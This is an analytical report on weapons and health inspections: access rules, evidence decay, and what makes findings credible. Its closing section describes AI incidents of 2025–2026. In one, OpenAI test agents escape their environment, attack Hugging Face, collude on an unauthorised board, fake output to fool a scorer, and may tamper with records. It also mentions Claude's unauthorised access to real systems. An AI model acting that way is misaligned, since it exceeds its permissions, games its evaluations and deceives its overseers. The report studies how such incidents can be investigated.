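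The IAEA can also demand complementary access to places beyond the usual inspection points if the state has an Additional Protocol. It must give at least 24 hours' notice for most places and two hours' notice for some visits within declared nuclear sites (Kerr and Nikitin 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). Military facilities are not exempt. However, the Protocol forbids the agency to check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically" (text reproduced in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*), so it has to be selective about its visits.

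By 2020 the IAEA had reported eight states to its Board for breaching their safeguards obligations, and none had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, probably in part because governments with undeclared nuclear work avoid signing one. But a Protocol can also lead a state to disclose such work. South Korea's took effect in February 2004, and that August, in connection with its first declaration, the country admitted that it had enriched milligrams of uranium in 2000 without telling the agency.

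If a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection. Heinonen (2010), in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, counted only two attempts, one in Romania at its own request and one in North Korea in 1993, after inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium work did not match their measurements. The Board declared access "essential and urgent", which obliged North Korea to agree, but it refused.

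The OPCW's challenge inspection is stronger, because any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the suspected state at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land. The state must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. A government that used all this time could keep them out of the buildings for about five days after learning of the request.

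The host would have trouble removing much in that time, though. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits, search departing lorries and take air and soil samples from a strip around the outside. Inside, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to buildings they pick at random. It must then try to show by other means that whatever it kept from them is unrelated to chemical weapons.

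In Iraq, the Security Council went further and allowed visits without notice. It could impose this because Iraq had lost a war and foreign troops were gathering on its border. The Council's orders alone had not been enough, since inspectors had spent the four years before November 2002 outside Iraq.

### Why governments leave the strongest powers unused

*Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) reports that no state requested a challenge inspection in the first 24 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and suggests several reasons. A request is an explicit accusation, and some governments regard it as a last resort. A request also leads to votes in an organisation that long preferred consensus, and perhaps to sanctions.

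The accuser also takes a risk by requesting an inspection. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can publicize the result. If the OPCW's Executive Council decides that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, the Council must consider charging the accuser some of the cost, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain publicly accused Russia but asked the OPCW only to confirm the identity of the poison. To demand an inspection in Russia, Britain would have had to name a site, and finding nothing at the wrong site would have helped Russia.

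Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that challenge inspections have gone unused when a great power protects the suspect. A government has little reason to request an inspection if it expects the protector to punish it, encourage the suspect to refuse entry, and veto any penalty in the Security Council. The voting rules don't explain the lack of requests, because stopping an inspection requires three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members to vote against it within 12 hours. Russia could not have blocked one in Syria without persuading dozens of other governments.

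In Syria, the OPCW's head negotiated the Fact-Finding Mission with the government. This got inspectors into the country, but the war forced the mission to depart from the Convention's standard procedures. Russia used those departures to question the mission's findings.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. The timetable supports this, since inspectors would have been inside a named building within about five days under the rules, and the missiles struck a week after the Douma attack. Inspectors could have tested the claim that the research centre near Damascus was part of a chemical weapons programme, though they would have learned little there about who attacked Douma. If Syria had refused the inspection,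 every member state would have seen it break a clear obligation.

The IAEA has been reluctant too. Its Board decided in the early 1990s that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". Heinonen later complained, just after leaving his post as the agency's head of safeguards, that some people took this to mean never. He wanted a special inspection in Syria, where the agency suspected that Israel had bombed a secret reactor in 2007, but the agency did not attempt one.

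### How quickly evidence disappears

Sarin binds to an enzyme in the blood, and laboratories can detect it there after the free poison has gone. The enzyme has a half-life of 5 to 16 days, according to *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents*. If the sarin marker disappears at the same rate, between a third and four-fifths of it was left when inspectors drew blood in Ghouta, five to eight days after the attack. After a month, between about 2% and 27% would be left. The team reached Damascus five months after the Khan al-Asal attack, when less than 0.2% would have remained.

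The attached sarin also changes chemically, a process called ageing. *Current Progress for Retrospective Identification of Nerve Agent Biomarkers in Biological Samples* warns that ageing can defeat a common test, which uses fluoride to release the sarin from the enzyme. Laboratories can look for the aged form instead. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* reports finding it in one victim's blood, along with three other signs of sarin that were detected by different methods, so a mistake in one method would not explain the other results.

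*Monitoring Exposure to Five Chemical Warfare Agents* (Yishai Aviram, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) explains that nerve agents' breakdown products reach the urine soon after exposure. In Ghouta, almost all the urine samples one laboratory tested were still positive after five to eight days. Soil can keep evidence for much longer, depending on the weather and how sheltered the spot is. Inspectors found intact sarin in Ghouta's eastern suburbs a week after the attack. In 1992, investigators from two human-rights groups took samples from bomb craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq, and a British laboratory found traces of sarin and mustard gas from an attack four years earlier.

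Chlorine is much harder to trace, although it accounted for 89% of the chemicals used in Syrian attacks between 2013 and 2018. Sunlight breaks the gas down within minutes, according to *Novel chlorinated phospholipids*. In the animal experiments in *Recapitulation of human pathophysiology and identification of forensic biomarkers*, some chlorinated fats in the blood stayed high for the 24 hours of observation, and the researchers guessed that these fats would last 72 hours or more. But the body also makes reactive chlorine compounds when it fights an infection, so a positive result can be ambiguous. Researchers are looking for more dependable markers in hair, as in *Influence of Chlorinating Agents on the Formation of Stable Biomarkers in Hair*. In Douma, wood and other building materials still held useful traces after two weeks or more.

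Uranium lasts for billions of years, so a government trying to get rid of it can only remove or bury it. After Israel bombed the Syrian building in September 2007, Syria cleared the site. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and still found particles of processed uranium. In 2024 the agency sampled three related places and found a significant number of uranium particles at one, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

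In July 2026 Syria's new government told the agency about an undeclared store and invited inspectors to examine it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the inspectors found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and that excavators at the bombed site uncovered a reactor's cooling system. Nearly 19 years after the bombing, these finds confirmed the agency's 2011 conclusion that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

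Other nuclear evidence is easy to destroy. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting the IAEA take its standard measurements. Knowing each rod's position in the reactor would have helped inspectors work out how long the fuel had been there, and therefore whether North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted.

Early samples from an outbreak are irreplaceable partly because the virus keeps changing. The virus that causes COVID-19 gained roughly two mutations a month, and its two earliest known lineages differ at only two places in a genome of about 30,000 letters. Researchers trying to learn whether it jumped to people once or twice therefore need samples from the first few weeks. A patient infected in March 2020 carried a later version, and an antibody test a year later can show that a market trader had been infected but not precisely when. Animals are even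 harder to replace, because once traders have sold or killed theirs, another animal from the same farm may never have been exposed to the virus.

### Delays and results in nine cases

| Case | Days to access | Who controlled the site | What had gone | What investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 2013 | 5 to 7 after the attack | Rebels; the government controlled the way in | Original positions of some rocket parts | Sarin, with clear and convincing evidence |
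| Ukraine, 2022 | 8 after Russia's claim of October 23 | Ukraine, the accused | Nothing known | No sign of a dirty bomb at three sites |
| Douma, 2018 | 14 and 18 after the attack | Syria, the accused, and Russia | The gas, access to the bodies, most of one cylinder's frame | Probably chlorine; a later team blamed the air force |
| Iraq, 2002 | 19 after resolution 1441 | Iraq, the accused | Weapons destroyed in secret in 1991, and many records | No revived nuclear programme; chemical and biological questions open |
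| Syrian reactor, 2007 | About 290 after the bombing | Syria, the accused | The building | "Very likely" a reactor; confirmed in 2026 |
| Origin of COVID-19 | About 380 after the first notice | China | Market animals and early infections | Animal origin favoured, but no firm answer |
| Iran's bombed sites, 2025 | No access after about 540 | Iran, the accused | Track of the enriched uranium | Nothing firm about where it is now |
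| Khan al-Asal, 2013 | Never reached | Syria, which reported the attack | Nearly all the sarin marker in survivors' blood | Credible information that someone used chemical weapons |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Never reached | A jihadist group | The crater, under concrete | Sarin; the panel blamed Syria |

Short delays generally helped, but the length of the delay mattered less than whether anyone had saved the right evidence. Investigators never reached Khan Shaykhun, but they could study photographs of the crater and samples that other people had collected. The team investigating the origin of COVID-19 visited the Wuhan market, but by then the animals had been gone for a year.

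### What a refusal proves

How quickly a government admits inspectors can suggest whether it is innocent, but doesn't prove it. Ukraine wanted to clear its name and let inspectors in quickly. Assad's government was hiding tonnes of uranium and kept inspectors away from suspected nuclear sites for years. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that it finally let a team take samples in 2024, before its fall. The new government had much less to lose, because its enemy had hidden the uranium.

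Syria's behaviour in 2013 doesn't fit this pattern. The government took four days to let inspectors into Ghouta, where its forces had very likely carried out the attack. It took five months to agree on a visit to investigate the Khan al-Asal attack, even though it had asked the UN for that investigation, because it would not agree on which other attacks the team could examine.

Iraq is the clearest counter-example. It kept obstructing inspectors for years after it had destroyed its chemical stockpile. It had reason to fear spies among them. After his capture, Saddam Hussein also told his FBI interviewer, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He may have wanted to justify himself, but the explanation is plausible because Iraq had fought Iran for eight years and had since lost most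 of the weapons that might deter it.

How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose a guilty government would refuse 80% of the time, and an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this one is guilty. If innocent governments refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 94%. If innocent governments with dangerous enemies refuse 40% of the time, a refusal by such a government raises it only to 67%. That is a good reason to keep pressing for access, but a war started on that evidence would have a one-in-three chance of being fought over a weapon that doesn't exist.

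Destroying evidence without another reason to do so is usually a worse sign than refusing a visit. Syria said that Israel had bombed an ordinary building. The obvious way to prove this was to show inspectors the ruins, but Syria cleared them away. China's closure of the Wuhan market also deprived investigators of evidence, but any health authority might have closed it.

The IAEA can avoid guessing at motives by treating a refusal of access as a breach in itself. In April 1993 its Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement without having to decide whether the country was building a bomb. The IAEA reported that it could not verify whether North Korea had diverted nuclear material.

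### Investigating from outside

When inspectors can't enter, they can ask other people to bring samples out. The chain of custody then begins late, as it did for the concrete that provided some of the chlorine evidence from Douma. Inspectors can partly make up for this by comparing samples from opposing sides. At Khan Shaykhun, samples supplied by the Syrian government also contained sarin, which the government had no motive to add.

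Survivors who cross a border carry evidence of poisoning in their blood. Inspectors can draw the blood themselves and keep custody of it until it reaches the laboratory, but the test cannot show where the person was poisoned. Inspectors need interviews to establish the location, and the people who reach a refugee camp may all come from one side of the war. Interviews alone are often insufficient evidence, as the UN team that investigated "yellow rain" in the 1980s found.

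Satellite images raise fewer custody problems, since the IAEA can buy dated pictures from commercial companies and compare them. Images that a government supplies are harder to check. A satellite image can also show a lorry outside a tunnel without showing its cargo. The IAEA has relied heavily on satellites to monitor North Korea since its inspectors left in April 2009, and in 2017 it set up a team to follow the country's nuclear sites and prepare for future inspections.

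The IAEA uses cameras and seals, which can keep an unbroken record while inspectors are away. But the agency has to install them before a dispute begins, and the host can disconnect them. If it does, inspectors know when the record stopped but not what happened next.

A government cannot switch off sensors in other countries. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests has a worldwide network of 337 facilities, and its stations registered the tremor from North Korea's first test in October 2006. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon that fitted the explosion. The network collected this evidence itself, so North Korea could not tamper with it. The method works only for events that shake the ground or send something detectable across a border, so it would not detect a gas attack on a village.

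## Why some findings were believed and others were not

Good evidence collected in time still has to persuade people. The IAEA was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2003, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway. Whether a finding was correct, whether people believed it, and whether anyone acted on it are separate outcomes, and saying that the inspections failed conflates them.

| Finding | Was it correct? | Who believed it? | What governments did |
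|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme (IAEA, 2003) | Yes | Much of the Security Council took it seriously; American leaders rejected it | The United States and Britain invaded |
| Syria's bombed building was very likely a reactor (IAEA, 2011) | Yes, confirmed in 2026 | Most IAEA Board members that voted; Syria denied it | Israel had already bombed the building; the Board told the Security Council, which did nothing |
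| Someone used sarin in Ghouta (UN, 2013) | Yes | Nearly every government, though Russia blamed rebels | Syria agreed to disarm, mainly because of an American threat and a Russian offer |
| Syria was responsible for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun (JIM, 2017) | Very likely | Western governments; Russia and Syria rejected it | The United States had already fired missiles; Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal |
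| Syrian aircraft dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah (OPCW, 2020) | Probably | Most OPCW members that voted; Syria and Russia rejected it | Members suspended Syria's voting rights |
| A Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on Douma (OPCW, 2023) | Much more likely than staging | Western governments; Russia, Syria and some academics rejected it | Three countries had fired missiles in 2018, before any finding |
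| Three Ukrainian sites showed no sign of a dirty bomb (IAEA, 2022) | Almost certainly | The 24 governments that welcomed it; Russia rejected it | The Board welcomed it; nothing more was necessary |
| Iran showed no credible sign of a current weapons programme (IAEA, 2025) | Nobody has published proof otherwise | American intelligence held a similar view; Israel said the opposite | Israel and the United States bombed Iran |
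| A laboratory origin of COVID-19 was "extremely unlikely" (WHO and China, 2021) | Unknown | WHO's own head and 14 governments had doubts about the study | China refused further studies |

Only the Ltamenah finding led directly to a penalty for the state it blamed. In five of the other cases, governments used force before the inspectors had reported or despite what they reported. In the case of the Syrian reactor, the inspectors were right and convinced most of the governments that voted, but the Security Council did not respond.

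The column on belief records what governments said in public. Some Russian officials may have privately accepted that Syria used sarin but rejected the finding because Syria was an ally. In that case, more evidence would not have changed their public position.

Public opinion may not decide the matter either. On the eve of Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed American military action, according to the University of Maryland's *Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less*. President Trump ordered the bombing nine days later. (The poll measured support for using force, not trust in the IAEA.)

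Inspectors can also reassure people wrongly, as the IAEA did over Iraq before 1991. Trust is only desirable if the body deserves it.

### What distrust does to a finding

Suppose an outsider thinks a claim that a country is hiding a weapon is 30% likely to be true. Suppose also that inspectors detect a weapon in 80% of the cases where the claim is true and raise a false alarm in 5% of the cases where it is false. Of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true, and the inspectors would miss 60 of them. The other 700 would be false, and the inspectors would correctly clear 665. Of the 725 clean reports, 60 would be wrong, so a clean report cuts the chance that the claim is true from 30% to about 8%.

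Now suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the body clears the accused whatever it finds. The chance of a clean report rises from 20% to 60% if the claim is true, and from 95% to 97.5% if it is false. The same clean report now lowers the outsider's belief in the claim only to about 21%. The outsider learns much less from the report, even if the inspectors' work was just as good.

How far an accusation should move an outsider depends on the direction of the suspected bias. If this body accuses the country instead, the outsider should move to about 87%, exactly as with a fully trusted body, because a body that always clears countries would never have issued that report. An outsider who suspects with 50% probability that the body always accuses should move only to about 42%. Someone who thinks the OPCW is a Western tool and reads that it has blamed Syria is in roughly this position.

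People who start out nearly certain are harder to persuade. Someone who thinks the claim is 90% likely, and sees the same 50% chance that the body always clears the accused, should still think the claim is about 85% likely after a clean report, and should now put the chance that the body is biased at 78%. This resembles the way Dick Cheney dismissed the IAEA's findings on Iraq in March 2003. The arithmetic behind such a reaction can be sound, but the mistake is being 90% sure to begin with, which inspectors can do little to change.

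### Three theories and how they fit the cases

Alexander Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), asked why a powerful state would seek the Security Council's approval for a war it could fight alone. Foreign leaders worry about what such a state really wants. If it accepts delay, bargaining and scrutiny, they can infer that its aims are limited, because a more aggressive state would not accept those constraints. Foreign publics know little about the dispute, so they use the Council's approval to judge the policy. That approval is informative because the Council's members have opposed interests, and a policy that satisfies all of them probably doesn't serve just one. Approval from a coalition of the state's friends is much less informative.

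Terrence Chapman, another political scientist, similarly argued that people learn most from the approval of a body they expected to object. In 2004, he and Dan Reiter found that American presidents' approval ratings rose by up to nine points more in a military dispute if the Security Council supported them.

Thompson cites a January 2003 poll in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the United Nations over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. That fits the theory, though some respondents may simply have distrusted Bush.

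The theory explains less well how governments react when they have a stake in the answer. Russia voted to create the JIM but rejected its findings against Syria. Opposed interests can also make a report less informative if the members have to agree on the text. In the 2021 Wuhan study, Chinese and international experts reportedly bargained over how to rate the laboratory-origin hypothesis. Readers could not tell how much of the agreed wording reflected evidence and how much was conceded to reach agreement. A rival's concession is better evidence when it is not part of such a bargain. In 2019, for example, Russia stated in writing that it did not contest the possible presence of chlorine gas in the Douma cylinders.

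Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compares the performance of 53 international organisations, rather than trust in them, using ratings from official assessments by five governments and a survey of the organisations' staff. Lall argues that the main obstacle to good performance is governments using an organisation for narrow national ends, more than officials pursuing their own. Organisations should do better if their staff set the agenda, no single state can block decisions, and some money comes from outside governments. Independence in practice should matter more than formal rules, which Lall expected to make only a weak difference because nobody can force governments to obey them.

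The Syrian cases support the point about blocking decisions. The JIM depended on the Security Council, where one veto could end it, while the OPCW's Identification Team depends on majority votes and was still publishing reports in 2026. Iraq shows the limit of the argument. UNMOVIC employed its own inspectors, unlike its predecessor, and its cautious reports have held up well, but they did not persuade Washington. Lall's ratings measure whether an organisation meets its goals, uses money well and responds to those it serves, not whether anyone believes its reports.

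Lall also argues that technical complexity protects an organisation, because governments can't easily interfere in work they don't understand. But it also makes inspectors' findings hard for outsiders to check. In the Douma dispute, few people could judge the arguments about how a gas cylinder breaks through concrete, so most had to decide whom to trust.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, point out that a government with secret evidence of cheating often withholds it, because publishing a satellite picture or an intercepted call shows the cheat how to avoid being caught again. In 1978, for instance, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not release them. Carnegie and Carson think an international agency should sometimes take in governments' secrets and use them without passing them on.

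*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines intelligence sharing with the IAEA. According to a summary of the article, governments shared more intelligence as the agency got better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because other things also affected how many countries built secret facilities. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes intelligence sharing as risky for both sides but critical to verification.

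Outsiders can't examine the evidence that governments give inspectors in confidence. The government supplying the evidence also chooses what to include, which was Iran's complaint about documents from Israel. Inspectors can reduce this problem by using a tip to decide where to look and then relying on what they find there, such as the uranium particles they collected in Iran. Inspectors must also keep confidential evidence secure, and both Iranian and American spying on them has given governments reason to doubt that they can.

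### What survey experiments have found

The most relevant recent experiment is in Morse and Pratt's *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), which asked about 2,800 Americans in September 2024 to imagine that an unnamed country might have invaded its neighbour, or was imprisoning members of opposition groups. Some respondents read that the accused government declined to comment. Others read a denial, an argument that the law was obsolete, or an excuse, such as that the invasion was self-defence against a country that harboured terrorists. Some of them then read a reply from a UN expert body. When the government denied an invasion, for example, the experts replied that physical evidence and witnesses confirmed the invasion.

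Denials made respondents less certain of the government's guilt by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and reduced their willingness to punish it by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied). The UN reply cancelled the effect on punishment. Excuses cut the punishment score by 0.28 points, compared with 0.16 for denials, and the UN reply recovered only about 0.1 of that. The argument that the law was obsolete had no significant effect.

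Morse and Pratt then repeated the experiment with 285 government officials recruited through LinkedIn, 56% of them American, and found a similar pattern. Only about 2% of the people they contacted took part, so these officials may not be typical.

These results are encouraging for inspectors when a dispute is about facts, but less so when a government admits what it did and argues that an emergency justified it. Inspectors can say whether a weapon was in a building, but they have no special authority on how much danger justifies a war.

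Reminding respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias made no significant difference to the effect of its replies. Accusations of bias could still do harm. The reminder was a single sentence, whereas Russia and Syria spent years attacking the OPCW, and Morse and Pratt acknowledge that their sample could have missed a small effect.

Two earlier experiments were more discouraging. Krebs (2015), in *Efficacy of International Law and Its Fact-Finding Institutions*, found that international reports on war crimes did not settle Americans' disagreements about what had happened or make them keener to punish offenders on their own side. Instead, the reports divided respondents along party lines. Loyalty would explain the difference from Morse and Pratt's result, since few people feel loyal to an unnamed country.

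A report's wording may also affect whether people believe it. *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding* uses surveys of 1,000 and 2,000 Americans in 2013 and 2014 and finds that legal verdicts and charged legal terms made reports less credible and persuasive. This gives inspectors a reason to separate their measurements from legal judgements. The Ghouta team did so, and governments that disagreed about the culprit could still accept that someone had used sarin.

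Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006) studied national public inquiries with two online experiments on 474 British citizens. Participants generally found inquiries no more credible than other sources of criticism. They found an inquiry credible if they found its conclusions acceptable. Some of this may be prejudice, but the arithmetic above shows that a careful person would also trust a source less after it reported something that seemed very unlikely.

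None of these experiments tests inspectors directly. No respondent compared a team that had visited a site with one that had not, two laboratories with one, or a unanimous report with one that recorded a dissent. The UN body in Morse and Pratt's study always confirmed the accusation, so the results can't show whether people would believe a report that cleared the accused.

The IAEA reviewed Japan's plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant, using a task force with experts from 11 countries, and concluded that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible (*Differences in community awareness regarding the discharge of treated water*). In June 2023, before the final assessment, Michigan Public (2023) reported a poll in which 84% of South Koreans disapproved of the release. South Korea's opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, attacked the credibility of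 the agency's assessment, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

In a later poll, 69% of South Koreans opposed the release. Dailymotion's *According to a survey, around 70% of South Koreans oppose the discharge* reports that almost 30% said they could not trust the IAEA's inspection, and 39% said Japan should not release the water whatever the agency found. The two polls came from different organisations, so the fall from 84% to 69% may have nothing to do with the IAEA. Someone who would oppose the release whatever the agency found may not be rejecting science, since a fisherman can believe the water is safe and still expect customers to stop buying his fish.

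### Which features earn trust

Publishing the evidence has the best record of getting findings believed. After Ghouta, published evidence helped persuade a sceptical specialist and let outsiders test the American account. Publication gives hostile readers more to criticise, but it also lets others check whether those criticisms are sound.

Testing a sample at several laboratories protects against one laboratory's error or dishonesty, but not against someone tampering with the sample before it arrives. When two laboratories agree on the chemical, opponents tend to shift their argument to the chain of custody or to who used the weapon, which is still progress because less is in dispute.

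Funding is a poor predictor of what inspectors will find, despite what critics often suppose. In January 2020, WHO's head was praising China even though the United States was WHO's largest donor. WHO's need for Chinese data and access better explains the praise. In 2003, the IAEA contradicted the United States, the largest contributor to its budget. Dependence on a few donors is still a danger, since a government can leave and stop paying.

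Staffing deserves more attention, because a single conflict of interest can discredit a whole team. Peter Daszak may have judged the evidence in Wuhan fairly, but someone without his ties to the laboratory under suspicion could have done the job. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would exclude anyone with current ties to government or industry from the panel's main expert committee. The same rule would be hard to apply to weapons inspectors, since many of the people who know how to handle nerve agent work for governments.

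The same proposal would let any government on the panel's council add a dissenting footnote, but require a two-thirds vote to change the experts' text. Recorded dissent has worked reasonably well. Few people remember that a Cuban scientist objected in a footnote to part of WHO's 2025 report on the origin of COVID-19, while the OPCW spent years dealing with an objection it had left out of its Douma report. A published dissent can make a finding look weaker at first, but the finding looks much worse if the dissent is left out and leaked ten weeks later.

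A record of findings against every side is valuable, but some findings are better evidence of independence than others. The OPCW and the JIM needed no courage to blame Islamic State for three attacks, because no government was defending it, though supporters of the two bodies cite these findings as proof of balance. The IAEA's reports on Iraq in 2003 are better evidence, because its inspectors contradicted a superpower that was about to go to war.

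### How governments politicised inspections

Lesch (2023), in *Contested Facts*, counted 78 UN fact-finding missions since 1960 and examined how such missions gain or lose trust when governments write the mandate, when investigators do their work, and when the report comes out. Governments in the cases covered here interfered at all three stages:

- They wrote or ended the mandate. The Human Rights Council told one commission to examine Israel's conduct in Lebanon but not Hezbollah's in Israel, and Russia used its veto to close the JIM.
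- They fought over appointments. American pressure helped remove the OPCW's first head in 2002. In May 2019 Syria refused a visa to the chief of the new Identification Team, according to Al-Bab, and in 2026 Ukraine objected to a Russian whom it had sanctioned taking a senior IAEA post.
- They used the budget. Opponents of the Identification Team tried to block the OPCW's spending plan in 2018, and the United States withdrew from WHO.
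- They exploited leaks. Russia used the internal dispute over Douma to attack the OPCW's whole investigation, and Iran presented routine Israeli papers as proof of a conspiracy.
- They bargained over the text, as reportedly happened in the Wuhan study.
- They quoted selectively. In 2025 Israel cited the IAEA Board's finding against Iran but left out the agency's statement that it had no credible sign of a current weapons programme.

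Selective quotation is the hardest of these problems to prevent because a government can do it without a vote, a veto or a stolen file. Inspectors can at least state their conclusion about the alleged threat, and what they could not establish, in the first paragraph of a report, and correct misleading quotations the same day. Grossi's televised statement that the IAEA had no proof of an organised Iranian effort to build a bomb came after the bombing had started and would have been more useful earlier.

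## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and who checked them

Most evidence about an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, is in computer records that the developer keeps. No treaty lets inspectors demand these records. In four prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders saw only what the company or institute involved chose to show them, except where a state government used its legal powers.

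In these cases, companies and a British institute were describing their own models or tests, whereas in most of the weapons cases the accuser was describing an enemy. A developer has reason to play down a failure, but it may also gain from exaggerating how powerful its model is.

| Case | Who reported it | Who held the evidence | Who checked it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Mostly OpenAI | Three outside researchers, on site 8 days after OpenAI's announcement; later California |
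| British hacking test, July 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute itself within a week and again in October; Anthropic was analysing it by the end of August |
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic and the victims | No outsider in public |
| Warning about Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic and the organisations it invited | The invited organisations could try the model; others had only published evidence |

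### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of these agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI announced the attack on July 21.

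Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had its server records. It reported that the intruders had reached five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning the models write out before they act.

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. It also let in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.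 About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were looking for ways to cheat. Their reasoning suggested that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal answers, a motive Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own servers.

The researchers' first visit, at the end of July, lasted two days. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected. It later added about 200 more and, late on the last day, the full message board of about 1.2 million entries. The researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. During a second visit, they worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI then put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search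 that the researchers could check.

To test whether this larger set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Every transcript in the first set could have been genuine, and the set would still have left out most of what happened. The IAEA makes the same distinction between correctness and completeness. The researchers did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

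In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent faked output. The examples were small, obvious tests and seemed aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI did not copy the message board until July 20, and it has said that by then agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them delete messages. A chain of custody protects evidence only after someone collects it, so it could not rule out earlier tampering with the board.

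The researchers could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigating researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5%. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The researchers spot-checked its work but could not rule out that it had lied to them. The OPCW would be in a similar position if it had to send samples to a laboratory whose staff were among the suspects.

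METR and Redwood took no fee, though OpenAI gave them computing credits worth about $400,000. Their dependence on OpenAI's consent was a bigger problem than the money. The seven questions the two sides agreed on left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the agents' intrusion into its systems after July 13. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. The researchers wrote that their report disclosed any other removals important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their judgement calls. WHO had a similar worry about access when it praised China in January 2020.

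Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, argued that a report OpenAI could edit was not independent. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the American agency that investigates air crashes. Their criticism of the terms is fair, but the outside report still told the public a good deal that OpenAI's did not. OpenAI's 37 pages and the researchers' 91 came out on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's version for including essentially none of the models' own words.

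A company can offer outside investigators better terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic then signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks to investigate, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

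### California's power to compel evidence

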